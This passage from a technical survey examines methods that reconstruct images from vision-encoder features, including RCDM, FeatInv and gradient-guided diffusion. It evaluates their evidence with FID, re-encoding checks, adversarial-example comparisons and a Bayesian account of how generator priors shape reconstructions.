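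If crowding explains the gap, the ranks can't be used to compare how accurately RCDM inverts different encoders. The same error in a sample would leave the rank at 1 in a sparse region and raise it in a crowded one. A fairer comparison would divide the distance between sample and target by the typical distance between two images of the same class.

Bordes and colleagues show distances from the target for one conditioning image with DINO and one with SimCLR's projector. In both cases, the samples were closer to the target than any image in the ImageNet training set. Nash and colleagues' model had failed a similar comparison. Bordes and colleagues' result also makes memorisation unlikely, since a generator that copied training photographs could not get closer to the target than the nearest photograph.

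### Are the samples realistic?

Ranks reveal nothing about whether a sample looks like a photograph. For that, Bordes and colleagues used FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced to evaluate image generators. It takes a set of real images and a set of generated ones and passes both through Inception, an image classifier. For each set, it computes the mean feature vector m and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Writing r for real and g for generated, the score is

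FID = ‖m_r − m_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r^{1/2} Σ_g Σ_r^{1/2})^{1/2} )

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (m_r − m_g)² + (s_r − s_g)², where s is the standard deviation. If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.6, FID is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. A score of 0 means that the means and covariances agree exactly.

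RCDM scored 19.0 on 10,000 samples. Dhariwal and Nichol's original model, which receives no representation, scored 26.8. IC-GAN, an earlier generator that also takes a representation as input, scored 21.6 when the researchers drew its representations in the same way.

The comparison with the original model gives RCDM an advantage. For each sample, Bordes and colleagues took the representation of a random training photograph and added a little noise. RCDM therefore started from a detailed description of a real scene, while the original model had no such description.

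FID is a coarse measure. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, notes that it uses only the means and covariances of the features, depends on how the images were resized, and can disagree with human judgement. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) stresses that estimates from finite samples are biased, so the score of 19.0 is comparable only with others computed from 10,000 images.

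*What FID Hides* (2026) gives an extreme example of both problems. It adjusted 512 images of noise until their Inception features had the same mean and covariance as those of real photographs. The adjusted images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 real photographs.

FID also doesn't compare a sample with the representation that produced it, so a generator that didn't use h could score well. Together, the FID and the ranks suggest only that RCDM's samples resemble photographs about as closely as those of good generators of its time, and that their representations are close to the target.

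### Backbone and projector

Many self-supervised methods attach a small network, the *projector*, to the end of the encoder's main body, the *backbone*, and apply the training objective to the projector's output. After training, users normally discard the projector and keep the backbone's output. Classifiers work better with the backbone's output than with the projector's, which is surprising because the objective is not applied to the backbone's output directly.

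Bordes and colleagues trained separate RCDMs on the outputs of backbones and projectors, then drew seven samples from each, all conditioned on the same photograph of an animal. Samples from the backbones were very similar to one another and kept the animal's pose and size. Samples from the projectors varied much more. In a second figure with nine samples per model, some projector samples showed a different class of object.

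Those observations are based on a few pictures, but classification accuracy supports the general conclusion. Bordes and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the backbone and projector outputs of four encoders. Accuracy on the ImageNet validation images was between 69.1% and 74.8% with the backbones and between 61.2% and 64.9% with the projectors.

Some of the same researchers followed up in *Guillotine Regularization* (Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022). They rendered three-dimensional objects with controlled rotation, floor colour and lighting, then trained linear models to predict these values from each layer of a SimCLR encoder. The predictions were most accurate before the projector, at the last stage of the backbone for rotation and at the stage before it for the colour of the light. Appalaraju and colleagues had earlier inverted the outputs of both the backbone and the projector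 with the Deep Image Prior, and also judged the backbone's more useful for classification. The difference between the two therefore also appears without a diffusion model.

*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) examines how the projector loses this information in a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR on small photographs. Chaudhry rotated each of 15 images through a range of angles and measured how widely the representations spread. The mean squared spread was 0.0225 in the backbone and 0.0010 in the projector, about 22 times smaller.

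Most of that reduction reflects a general change of scale. Distances between rotated versions of an image shrank by a factor of 4.8 and distances between classes by a factor of 3.9, so the projector compressed rotation only slightly more than class differences. The classifiers provide stronger evidence of a loss. Accuracy fell from 52.3% to 37.6% for a linear classifier, and from 55.5% to 43.6% for a small non-linear one. The smaller drop for the non-linear classifier suggests that the projector keeps some of the information but makes it harder for a linear classifier to use.

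Barlow Twins is an exception to the pattern in the RCDM pictures. Bordes and colleagues found little difference between the samples from its backbone and its projector, except that the projector's were less sensitive to colour. The Barlow Twins projector outputs 8,192 numbers, four times as many as its backbone, while DINO's projector outputs only 256. Output size may therefore explain some of the contrast between DINO's backbone and projector. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Chaudhry's projector lost information although its output was four times as large as the backbone's.

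### Scale, colour and position

Bordes and colleagues tested the common claim that self-supervised encoders are insensitive to the changes applied to images during training, such as recolouring. They shifted a photograph vertically, zoomed in and out, converted it to greyscale, and altered its colours. For each version, they drew three samples from the backbone representations of DINO, SimCLR and a supervised encoder, and checked whether the samples changed with the photograph.

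The samples reflected the changes of scale, turned grey when the photograph did, and kept the altered colours of the background. Only the vertical shift made no visible difference. Samples from the supervised encoder also reflected scale and colour, but they varied much more in other ways, including the style of the objects and the contents of the background.

The projectors behaved more as the common belief predicts. Samples from DINO's projector still followed the object's scale but no longer showed whether the photograph was grey or what colour its background was. SimCLR's projector kept some information about the background. The appendix repeats the test on other photographs and finds similar results, but no one counted how often the samples followed each change.

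One clear counterexample refutes a claim of complete invariance. For example, if the samples reliably turn grey when the input does, the representation must contain something that depends on colour. The lack of response to vertical shifts is harder to interpret, because ResNet-50 averages its features over all positions, which weakens information about position however the encoder was trained.

This result suggests that the search at least partly caused the poor colours in earlier inversions of self-supervised encoders with the Deep Image Prior. A generator trained on many photographs can learn to detect a faint colour signal that a short search barely uses.

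RCDM also helped diagnose a failed encoder. Bordes and colleagues trained the encoder with VICReg, another self-supervised method, using random crops but no colour changes. A linear classifier on its features reached 95% accuracy on the training images but only about 20% on the validation images. Samples from the representation of a guitar had the right colours but nothing like the right shape. Without colour changes in training, the encoder could apparently match two crops of a photograph by colour alone.

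Something similar happened early in normal training. After one pass through the training images, the representation of a parrot produced vehicles in the parrot's colours. After five passes, the shapes were better defined. Both observations come from a handful of samples, but the accuracy figures make the explanation for the failed encoder more credible.

### Adversarial examples

Bordes and colleagues next applied an attack called the fast gradient sign method to a photograph of a dog. The attack raises or lowers each pixel value by a fixed amount ε, in whichever direction pushes a classifier towards another class, here "lion". They then drew RCDM samples from the altered photograph's representation.

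With the supervised encoder, the samples showed lions even when the alteration was too small to see, but with SimCLR and SwAV they showed dogs until the alteration was plainly visible. Bordes and colleagues concluded that self-supervised representations appear more robust.

The pictures of lions show that the attack moved the supervised encoder's features for the dog to a region that normally belongs to lions, so the mistake began in the encoder and not only in the classifier's last layer. However, the comparison between encoders relies on one photograph, and a larger experiment suggests the opposite for the two self-supervised encoders displayed. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, ran the same kind of attack, along with many others, on ImageNet classifiers built from ResNet-50 encoders. The table gives accuracy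 in per cent for six of the eight encoders.

| Encoder | No attack | Fast gradient sign, weaker setting | Average over all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.1 | 38.8 | 34.5 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 24.3 | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 24.7 | 32.6 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 24.7 | 34.2 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 42.4 | 36.5 |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 | 42.7 | 40.5 |

Under the fast gradient sign attack, SimCLR and SwAV lost far more accuracy than the supervised encoder. Çağatan and colleagues still consider self-supervised encoders generally more robust, because most of them lost a smaller share of their accuracy on average across all the attacks. The averages partly support that view, but the self-supervised methods differ more from one another than they do, as a group, from the supervised encoder. The dog photograph was probably unrepresentative.

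### Masking dimensions that neighbours share

In the last group of experiments, Bordes and colleagues edited the representation itself. After ReLU and averaging, some of a backbone's 2,048 numbers are zero for a given photograph. The researchers took a photograph of a dog wearing clothes and found the images with the closest SimCLR representations. They counted how many of these neighbours had a non-zero value in each dimension, set the most widely shared dimensions to zero in the original photograph's representation, and sampled images from the edited version.

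The samples showed various clothes, with no dog and none of the original background. Only one dog in the group wore clothes, so the shared dimensions seem to have encoded what the neighbours had in common. When the researchers filled those dimensions with values from another dog that wore no clothes, RCDM generated images of that dog in various clothes.

In another example, masking the most widely shared dimensions removed the background and left the dog. When the least shared dimensions were masked instead, the background stayed fixed while the dog's breed changed from sample to sample. Bordes and colleagues conclude that self-supervised encoders store object and background partly in different dimensions. They found the method worked less well with supervised encoders, which they think discard most details unrelated to the class.

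All of this evidence is displayed samples. The examples show that masking removes whatever the chosen neighbours share, which was the dog and background in one case and only the background in another. Masking therefore doesn't identify a fixed set of "background dimensions" that works for every photograph.

Masking may also produce a vector that no photograph would, and RCDM never trained on such vectors. Two simple checks would strengthen the result. One is to mask the same number of randomly chosen dimensions and see whether the samples lose the same content. The other is to pass the samples back through the encoder and check that the masked dimensions are still close to zero.

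### RCDM and the Deep Image Prior

Bordes and colleagues compared RCDM with DIP on two pictures, a dog from the ImageNet validation set and NASA's photograph of the Earth. They inverted four representations of each: the pooled vectors of an untrained, a supervised and a DINO-trained ResNet-50, and the output of DINO's projector. RCDM's images were much clearer. It was hardly possible to tell from DIP's images that the supervised encoder had lost the dog's background, but this was easy to see in RCDM's because the background changed from sample to sample.

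The comparison shows that RCDM gives more readable pictures from a pooled vector, at least for these two inputs. It is less informative about the studies that relied on DIP, because Zhao and colleagues inverted the much larger feature map. DIP uses no training photographs, so it does worse than RCDM when the target constrains the image as little as a pooled vector does.

The RCDM paper's description of DIP is also puzzling because its formula compares the generator's output with the photograph, whereas DIP inversion compares their features. The formula probably contains a notation error, since a generator fitted to the photograph itself would eventually reproduce it regardless of what the encoder had kept.

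Clarity is a poor guide to which method is more faithful, because RCDM learned from ImageNet what sharp photographs look like. Bordes and colleagues report no feature distances for the DIP images, which might match the target representation better despite looking worse. The Earth image is a useful second test because it differs from most ImageNet photographs. However, RCDM can fail on inputs further from its training images, as it did with street-scene segmentation masks until the researchers retrained it on such masks. A fair comparison would give both methods the same representation, run DIP from several starting points, and score every resulting image with the re-encoding check.

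## Diffusion with spatial features and without retraining

RCDM inverts a pooled vector with a generator trained for one encoder. Two later approaches each remove one of these restrictions. FeatInv gives a diffusion model the whole feature map, so the model also receives the position of each feature. Guided sampling uses the encoder's gradients to direct each denoising step of an existing diffusion model, so it doesn't require training a new generator.

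### What averaging removes

ResNet-50's pooled vector averages the features over 49 positions, so changing the features at each position p by d_p leaves it the same whenever d₁ + d₂ + … + d₄₉ = 0. For example, a feature can become stronger at the left edge and weaker by the same amount at the right. The condition places 2,048 equations on 100,352 numbers, so 98,304 independent directions of change have no effect on the pooled vector. Many of these changes would give a feature map that no photograph produces, so the count overstates the practical loss. Moving an object from one part of the scene to another is a change that photographs can produce, and it leaves the pooled vector roughly the same.

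### Attaching a feature map to a frozen generator

Neukirch and colleagues built FeatInv on MiniSD, a version of Stable Diffusion that makes 256 × 256 pixel images. Stable Diffusion is a widely used model that makes images from text descriptions by removing noise from a compressed code and then decoding the code into pixels.

FeatInv connects the encoder to MiniSD through a ControlNet, an add-on that gives an existing diffusion model a new kind of input, such as a depth map, without changing the model's own weights. For ResNet-50, the procedure is:

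1. Run a photograph through the encoder and take the 7 × 7 × 2,048 feature map just before pooling.
2. Enlarge the grid to 32 × 32 by interpolating between neighbouring positions.
3. Use a small convolutional network to turn the 2,048 numbers at each position into 320, the format that MiniSD uses internally.
4. Pass the result to trainable copies of MiniSD's blocks, and add their outputs to those of the frozen originals.
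5. Train the copies and the small network to predict noise, as in ordinary diffusion training.

Suppose B is a frozen block with input u, and B′ is its trainable copy, which also receives the features c. The combined output is

B(u) + Z(B′(u, c))

Z is a convolution whose weights start at zero, so the combined model at first behaves exactly like MiniSD. These weights still have non-zero gradients, so training gradually gives the features more influence. The text prompt is the same for every photograph, a generic request for a detailed, professional image.

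Like RCDM, FeatInv never uses the encoder's gradients, so the re-encoding check is a meaningful test of its samples.

### How closely the samples match

Neukirch and colleagues inverted ten validation images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt (the newer of the two) and the vision transformer SwinV2. To compare each reconstruction with its original, they computed the cosine similarity at each position of the feature map and took the median. They also checked how often the encoder's top class for the original was its top class, or among its top five, for the reconstruction. The figures below come from the May 2025 manuscript, which they extended considerably for publication, so the final figures may differ.

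| Encoder | Cosine | Same first choice | In first five | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 63% | 87% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 0.50 | 68% | 90% | 18.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 94% | 7.1 |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 95% | 11.6 |

In the examples shown, reconstructions from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 closely followed the original's layout, colours and fine detail. Those from ResNet-50 had the right composition but often the wrong textures and colours.

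Neukirch and colleagues consider the match for the two newer encoders very good, but a cosine of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of 52 degrees between the two vectors. They don't report the cosine for two different photographs of the same class, which would show how much of the similarity comes from the subject alone.

The label scores do have such a reference point, from images MiniSD made with the class named in the prompt and no features. ResNet-50 assigned 68% of these images to the named class, slightly better than the 63% agreement for images made from ResNet-50's own features. For SwinV2, the class name alone gave 72%, compared with 81% with features. Label agreement is therefore weak evidence that a reconstruction contains more than the right kind of object. Evidence about layout and detail has to come from the cosines and the pictures.

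Neukirch and colleagues attribute the gap between ResNet-50 and the newer encoders mainly to their representations, and to a difference between older and modern architectures. The second ResNet-50 weakens the architectural explanation, since a newer training recipe alone raised the cosine from 0.40 to 0.50. ConvNeXt and SwinV2 were also trained on a larger version of ImageNet and take larger images. SwinV2's input is 384 pixels wide, which gives a 12 × 12 grid, so the generator receives features for 144 positions instead of 49.

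In another test, each encoder classified the images made from the others' features. The entries show agreement on the first choice. Agreement on the first five choices ranged from 85% to 95% and was lowest for images made from ResNet-50's features.

| Features from | Judged by ResNet-50 | Judged by ConvNeXt | Judged by SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| ConvNeXt | 72% | 76% | 80% |
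| SwinV2 | 77% | 79% | 81% |

The scores depend much more on the row than on the column, so the images don't seem to rely on patterns that only one encoder responds to. ResNet-50's agreement was higher on images made from SwinV2's features than on images made from its own. ResNet-50's feature map fully determines its classification, so a perfect inversion of that map would give 100% agreement. The missing 37% is therefore due to the generator's error and is not evidence of what ResNet-50 discarded.

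### Showing what a concept does to the picture

A generator that accepts feature maps can also show the effect of editing a feature map. Researchers often look for *concepts* in a network, which are directions or groups of directions in feature space that seem to correspond to something a person would recognise. In a language model, they can strengthen or weaken a concept and read how the text changes. An image classifier outputs only class scores, so Neukirch and colleagues use FeatInv to turn the edited features into a picture.

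They first split the feature vector at each position into a sum of parts, one for each concept and one for the remainder. They then reduce one part to a quarter of its size:

φ′ = φ − 0.75 φ_c

Here φ is the original vector and φ_c is the part that belongs to concept c. FeatInv generates one image from the original map and one from the edited map, starting from the same noise so that differences between the two come from the edit. It then computes the distance between their colours at each pixel and takes the median over five such pairs of images to map where the picture changed.

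For photographs of the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, ConvNeXt's features split into three concepts. Weakening one mainly changed the sky and background, weakening another mainly changed the bird's head and breast, and weakening the third mainly changed the branches and leaves. The resulting maps are much finer than those from the usual method, which enlarges a coarse grid of concept strengths to the size of the photograph.

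The extra detail comes from the generator, though, and may not reflect the encoder. Once a map is edited, there may be no photograph that produces it. Neukirch and colleagues found that weakening a concept worked better than strengthening it, perhaps because strengthening produced larger values than those in FeatInv's training data. They saw a related problem when they blended the maps of two photographs. The re-encoded image usually matched the blended map worst when the two maps were mixed equally, although some blends produced a sensible image with the object from one photograph and the background of the other.

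Two controls would make the bunting example more convincing. Weakening a random group of directions of the same size would show how much of the picture changes after any edit. Re-encoding the edited image would show whether the edit weakened the chosen concept and left the others unchanged.

### Steering an existing model during sampling

FeatInv needs a new ControlNet for every encoder and layer. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (Shirahama, Yanobu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using Stable Diffusion without retraining. It leaves the prompt empty and adjusts each denoising step so that the image's features approach the target h.

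An encoder expects a clean image, but during sampling there is only a noisy code z_t. The method therefore works with an estimate of the finished picture:

1. Have Stable Diffusion predict the noise ε in z_t, and use it to estimate the clean code, ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε) / √a_t.
2. Decode ẑ₀ into a picture, round its pixel values as if saving it to a file, and run it through the encoder.
3. Compute the squared distance between the picture's features and h, and backpropagate it to z_t. This gives the slope g.
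4. Rescale g to the same length as ε, cut off extreme values, and form ε′ = ε + 4g.
5. Take the usual denoising step with ε′ in place of ε.
6. Add one step's worth of noise back and repeat, then move on to the next step.

The denoising step subtracts the predicted noise, so adding the slope to that noise moves the image downhill. (The published formula has a minus sign, which must be a slip, since it would increase the mismatch.)

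The first few steps largely determine the layout, so the method runs 1,000 repetitions at each of the first five steps and eight at each of the other 995. The extra repetitions appear to help only a little. They reduced the average squared distance for CLIP from 0.069 to 0.066 over 15 images, while the standard deviation between images was more than 0.03.

The weight of 4 in front of g is a compromise. A weight of 8 produced features closer to the target, but some of the images were too unrealistic to interpret.

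### What the guided images suggest about three encoders

Shirahama and colleagues inverted the features of 15 photographs with three encoders: a version of CLIP based on ResNet-50, an ordinary ResNet-50, and ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer trained to classify images. They ran the method three times per photograph and, from each run, kept the picture whose features were closest to the photograph's. The table compares the squared distances of these pictures from their targets with the average distances between real photographs.

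| Encoder | Different photographs | Ten similar elephant photographs | Generated image and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 6.77 | 1.40 | 0.02–0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 716 | 171 | 2.3–15.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 2,914 | 716 | 12–83 |

The generated images were far closer to their targets than the elephant photographs were to one another, but many still looked wrong. With CLIP, one photograph of a dog gave images of the right kind of dog outdoors, with something green around its neck as in the original, but the legs and tail were badly formed. Shirahama and colleagues conclude that CLIP is not very sensitive to anatomy.

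The images show that a dog with malformed legs can have almost the same CLIP features as a normal one, but not that the legs had no effect on the features. The method follows the encoder's gradient, as a pixel search does, so it could offset the effect of the legs with a faint pattern elsewhere in the picture. Distorting the legs in a real photograph and measuring the change in its features would directly test whether the legs have an effect.

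The images reconstructed from ResNet-50's features lost the green object, and one set showed cars with red parts, although in the photograph the red was a roof behind the car. Those from ViT-H/14 contained more of the original's details, including objects around the dogs' necks and tall buildings in the background of another scene. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that more accurate classifiers have more detailed features. Two classifiers and 15 photographs are too few to establish this, especially since the classifiers also differ in architecture and training.

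They also found that ViT-H/14's images tended to enlarge the main object and lose its surroundings, while CLIP's kept more of the context. They attribute this to ImageNet, where most photographs have one object near the centre. But some of ViT-H/14's images also had large black areas, which they attribute to the guidance changing the predicted noise too much. Stricter limits on the slope made these areas rarer. So the guidance may have removed some of the background that the encoder seemed to ignore.

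### Why FeatInv does badly with pooled vectors

To compare FeatInv with earlier work, Neukirch and colleagues also trained it on pooled vectors. The results were poor.

| Encoder, pooled | Cosine | Same first choice | In first five | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.09 | 22% | 47% | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.18 | 18% | 42% | 31.0 |
| SwinV2 | 0.14 | 23% | 47% | 36.2 |

They conclude that samples from pooled vectors are unreliable for studying a model's structure. Yet when Bordes and colleagues re-encoded RCDM's samples, which also came from pooled vectors, the original image was usually the closest of 50,000 images. The two experiments differ in several ways besides the encoders.

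| | RCDM | FeatInv with pooled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Whole network trained with the vector | Frozen MiniSD with a trained ControlNet |
| How the vector enters | Sets a scale and shift for each channel | Copied to all 32 × 32 positions |
| Text prompt | None | Generic, with strong influence |
| Main measure | Rank of the original by pooled vector | Cosine at each position, and label |

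The cosine score is unfair to pooled vectors because it tests a layout that the generator never received. If a map has the features (1, 0) on the left and (0, 1) on the right, swapping them leaves the average at (0.5, 0.5) but makes the cosine at each position 0. A sample could therefore match the pooled vector perfectly and still score 0.

The label scores avoid this problem, and they indicate that the generator failed to use the label information in the vectors. All three encoders compute their class scores from the pooled vector, so any image with exactly the right vector gets the right label. First-choice agreement was only 18% to 23%, so most samples must have had the wrong pooled vector. Even a prompt that named the class had done much better, at 68% to 72%.

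The most likely cause is how the vector enters the generator. ControlNets usually receive inputs that vary across the picture, such as outlines, but a vector copied to every position is the same everywhere. The design of this stage can matter a great deal. When Neukirch and colleagues fed SwinV2's full feature map into FeatInv through an attention module instead of interpolation and convolution, first-choice agreement fell from 81% to 55%.

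The prompt may have made matters worse. Its influence depends on a *guidance scale*, which Neukirch and colleagues set to 1.75 for feature maps and 8 for pooled vectors because those values gave the best FID. At low settings, the pooled version did not produce natural-looking images. At 8, the prompt, which is the same for every photograph, strongly affects every reconstruction.

RCDM's samples also match the original's representation less closely than the ranks suggest. Shirahama and colleagues report squared distances for 45 RCDM samples at the penultimate layer of a supervised ResNet-50. These average about 226, nearly a third of the average between different photographs. An original can still rank first at that distance if no other image is closer. Images from Shirahama and colleagues' own method averaged about 7 on the same vectors. The comparison favours their method, which minimises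 this same distance and keeps the best image from each run, but it shows that images with closely matching pooled vectors exist.

Pooling therefore removes information about layout, but it doesn't prevent a generator from matching the pooled vector. FeatInv's poor results with pooled features mostly reflect limits of FeatInv, not of pooling. Measuring the effect of pooling itself would require training a well-suited generator for each kind of input, on the same encoder, and comparing their samples by both pooled vector and layout.

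### Searching for the right starting noise

A diffusion model can also serve as the prior in an ordinary search. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, treat the entire generation process as one function D, which turns starting noise v into an image, and look for the v that minimises

‖f(D(v)) − h‖² + λ TV(D(v))

TV is total variation. Before each run, the method normalizes v to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because the diffusion model is designed for noise of that kind. The search takes 1,500 rounds and backpropagates through the encoder and all 20 denoising steps.

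Zhang and colleagues study this as an attack on privacy. Some systems run a network's first layers on a phone and send the features to a server to finish the computation. Anyone who obtains the features might reconstruct the photograph. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a pixel search and with a search that used the diffusion model's final decoder without the denoising. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels for 100 ImageNet photographs and three layers of ResNet-50, from the 2024 preprint.

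| Method | Layer 12 | Layer 24 | Layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 28.9 | 15.3 | 8.0 |
| Decoder only | 35.4 | 33.0 | 18.3 |
| Full diffusion model | 40.2 | 37.0 | 29.9 |

The denoising steps added between 4 and 5 decibels at layers 12 and 24 but almost 12 at layer 36, so the prior matters most at the layer whose features constrain the image least. The exact values may be unreliable because the printed PSNR formula omits the usual squaring, and some of the Inception scores, another measure of image quality, are below 1, which is impossible under the standard definition. Comparisons within the study are therefore safer than comparisons with other work.

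The method failed at deeper layers until Zhang and colleagues added a text prompt. They chose 30 photographs with simple backgrounds and described them with the phrases "blue sky", "a piece of grassland" or "snow". The prompt raised PSNR from 4.5 to 15.4 decibels for layer 16 of ResNet-18, from 5.2 to 14.9 for layer 48 of ResNet-50, and from 4.3 to 14.7 for layer 8 of a vision transformer.

The low scores without a prompt indicate that the search had broken down, since a plain mid-grey image scores at least 6 decibels against any photograph by the standard formula. The gain is also hard to attribute to the features, because the prompt describes much of the picture. The version with a prompt also includes a penalty that keeps v close to normally distributed noise, which may have helped by itself.

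A more specific prompt does not always improve the reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues saw no improvement for a photograph of a truck when they used a phrase about a yellow pickup by the road. They suspect that the phrase led the model to draw a truck of the wrong shape in the wrong place, and they found that simple descriptions of the background generally worked better.

### Choosing between training and guidance

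FeatInv needs many photographs and their features, but it doesn't need access to the encoder's internals. The two guided methods need no training set, and changing the encoder only requires a new function in step 2 or in the search, but they need the encoder's weights to compute gradients. For an attacker who can only submit images and observe the features, Zhang and colleagues train a network to predict the starting noise from the features. *What Your Features Reveal*, by Ren, He and colleagues, presents another method for this setting, and it also requires training.

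All these methods except RCDM need a good diffusion model already trained for the relevant kind of input. Neukirch and colleagues name this as a limitation. They tested FeatInv only on photographs and, briefly, on artworks. For the artworks, it reproduced the content well but the style less faithfully.

Guidance is better suited to finding out whether any image has a given set of features. Shirahama and colleagues tried this with CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared space. They took the features of six captions as targets and searched for matching images. The squared distances from the targets stayed between 36 and 83, and the images looked nothing like the photographs that the captions described. Part of the problem was that the caption vectors were more than four times as long as the image vectors. Rescaling the caption vectors reduced the distances to between 2.2 and 3.0,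 still far above the 0.15 or less that the method achieved for photographs.

They also multiplied the features of real photographs by 0.8 and 1.2, and the method matched these altered targets to within 0.11. The method can therefore match vectors somewhat away from those of real photographs, which makes it more likely that the caption vectors lie where CLIP places no natural image. FeatInv would probably return a plausible picture for such a target, and only re-encoding the picture would show that its features did not match.

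With guidance, the greater danger is that an image will pass the check for the wrong reason. Judging the images with a second encoder, as Neukirch and colleagues did for FeatInv, would help detect this. If a guided image of a dog matches the target in ResNet-50 but ConvNeXt does not classify it as a dog, the match probably depends on a pattern specific to ResNet-50.

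## How the prior shapes the picture, and how to test for it

Every method described so far combines the features with a preference among the images that fit them. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to do this:

p(x | h) ∝ p(h | x) · p(x)

The prior p(x) is the probability of image x before anyone has seen the features. The likelihood p(h | x) is the probability that image x would produce the features h. The posterior p(x | h) is the probability of image x given the features, and it equals the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the probabilities of all images add up to 1.

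An encoder normally computes the same features every time it receives the same image. The likelihood is then 1 for every image in the pre-image and 0 for all others. For two images x₁ and x₂ in the same pre-image, the likelihoods cancel:

p(x₁ | h) / p(x₂ | h) = p(x₁) / p(x₂)

The encoder therefore determines which images are possible, and the prior alone determines how often each of them appears.

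The main methods use the posterior differently. A pixel search maximises it by minimising the feature mismatch, which serves as −log p(h | x), plus the penalties, which serve as −log p(x). A decoder trained on squared error returns the posterior's average, and a conditional diffusion model draws samples from it. The Deep Image Prior has no formula for p(x), but its generator and optimiser reach some images more easily than others, which has an effect similar to that of an explicit prior.

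Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, apply the same rule to the single steps of a diffusion model. They study the repair of damaged photographs, where the damaged picture takes the place of h. The direction that makes a noisy image x_t more probable is the sum of two slopes:

∇ log p(x_t | h) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(h | x_t)

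The slope of the log prior, log p(x_t), pulls towards typical images, and the slope of the log likelihood, log p(h | x_t), pulls towards images that fit h. The likelihood removes a detail added by the prior only if it conflicts with h. Guided sampling with Stable Diffusion adds the two slopes explicitly. RCDM learns their sum, so inspecting the network does not reveal which one supplied a detail.

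### What different priors fill in

Suppose an encoder discards everything behind a photographed dog. A total variation prior would leave a flat patch there, and the Deep Image Prior might extend the texture of the dog's surroundings. A generator trained on photographs would probably draw a lawn or a sofa, because dogs often appear with them. Most viewers would take the flat patch for missing information, but they would see no sign in a sharp image of a sofa that the encoder never recorded one.

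Jin and colleagues distinguish plausible but unsupported details from visible defects such as distorted anatomy. A viewer can often spot a defect from the picture alone, but can detect an unsupported detail only by comparing the picture with the original.

Visible defects can also mislead. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on simple pictures with three columns. The left column could hold a triangle, the middle one a square and the right one a pentagon, and any column could be empty. A small fraction of the generated pictures contained the same shape twice, which never happened in training. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands generated some hands with extra or missing fingers.

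To find the cause, they trained a model on numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. Some of its 100 million samples fell in the empty gaps between neighbouring clusters. The correct slope of log p(x_t) changes abruptly in those gaps, but the network had learned a smoothed version of it. Adding training data or moving the clusters further apart made the stray samples rarer.

A generator's prior therefore only approximates its training images. Shirahama and colleagues obtained dogs with malformed legs from CLIP's features and attributed the malformations to CLIP, but the generator's prior could also explain them. They used Stable Diffusion, and Aithal and colleagues cite distorted hands and legs as one of its common faults. Generating dogs without any features and counting the malformed legs would show how many to expect from the generator alone.

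Aithal and colleagues also found that the model's estimate of the finished picture tended to fluctuate more during the last steps when a sample was impossible. On their artificial data, a filter based on this removed over 95% of the impossible samples and kept 96% of the others. The filter would not catch the sofa, because a sofa behind a dog is ordinary.

### Seven cows on grass

The prior can break Bordes and colleagues' rule that whatever stays constant across samples is encoded and whatever varies is not. Suppose that an encoder records that a photograph shows a cow but nothing about the ground beneath it, and that 95% of the generator's cows stand on grass regardless of the features. The probability that seven samples all show grass is

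0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

A reader who sees seven cows on grass would wrongly conclude that the encoder recorded the grass. More samples help only slowly, since it takes 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one cow off the grass.

The seven samples are weak evidence that the encoder recorded grass, even if it did. All seven would show grass if the encoder had recorded it, but there is a 70% chance that all seven would show it even if the encoder had not. The observation is therefore only 1.43 times as likely if the encoder recorded grass as if it did not, so a reader who began with even odds should move from 50% to 59%.

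Choosing a better photograph solves most of the problem. Suppose the other 5% of the generator's cows stand on beaches, and we invert a photograph of a cow on a beach. If the features contain nothing about the ground, three samples will all show a beach only once in 8,000 attempts. Dosovitskiy and Brox's blue apple was convincing for the same reason, since no reasonable prior would have supplied that colour.

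The prior can also hide information that the encoder recorded. Suppose the beach photograph's features are ten times as common among cows on beaches as among cows on grass. The odds of beach to grass rise from 5:95 to 50:95, so about 34% of correct samples show a beach. Most samples still show grass, but the ground varies between samples, so the rule would count information about the ground as discarded. Comparing the 34% with the 5% that the generator produces without the features would reveal that they contain some of this information.

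### A failure that lay in the generator

A reconstruction can be bad because the generator never learned to produce that kind of image. Bordes and colleagues took an RCDM trained on ImageNet and gave it the DINO features of pictures unlike its training photographs, including microscope images of cells, sketches, cartoons and a statue. The samples shared some characteristics with these originals. The method had much more trouble with segmentation masks from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. In these masks, each kind of object, such as road or car, has a single flat colour.

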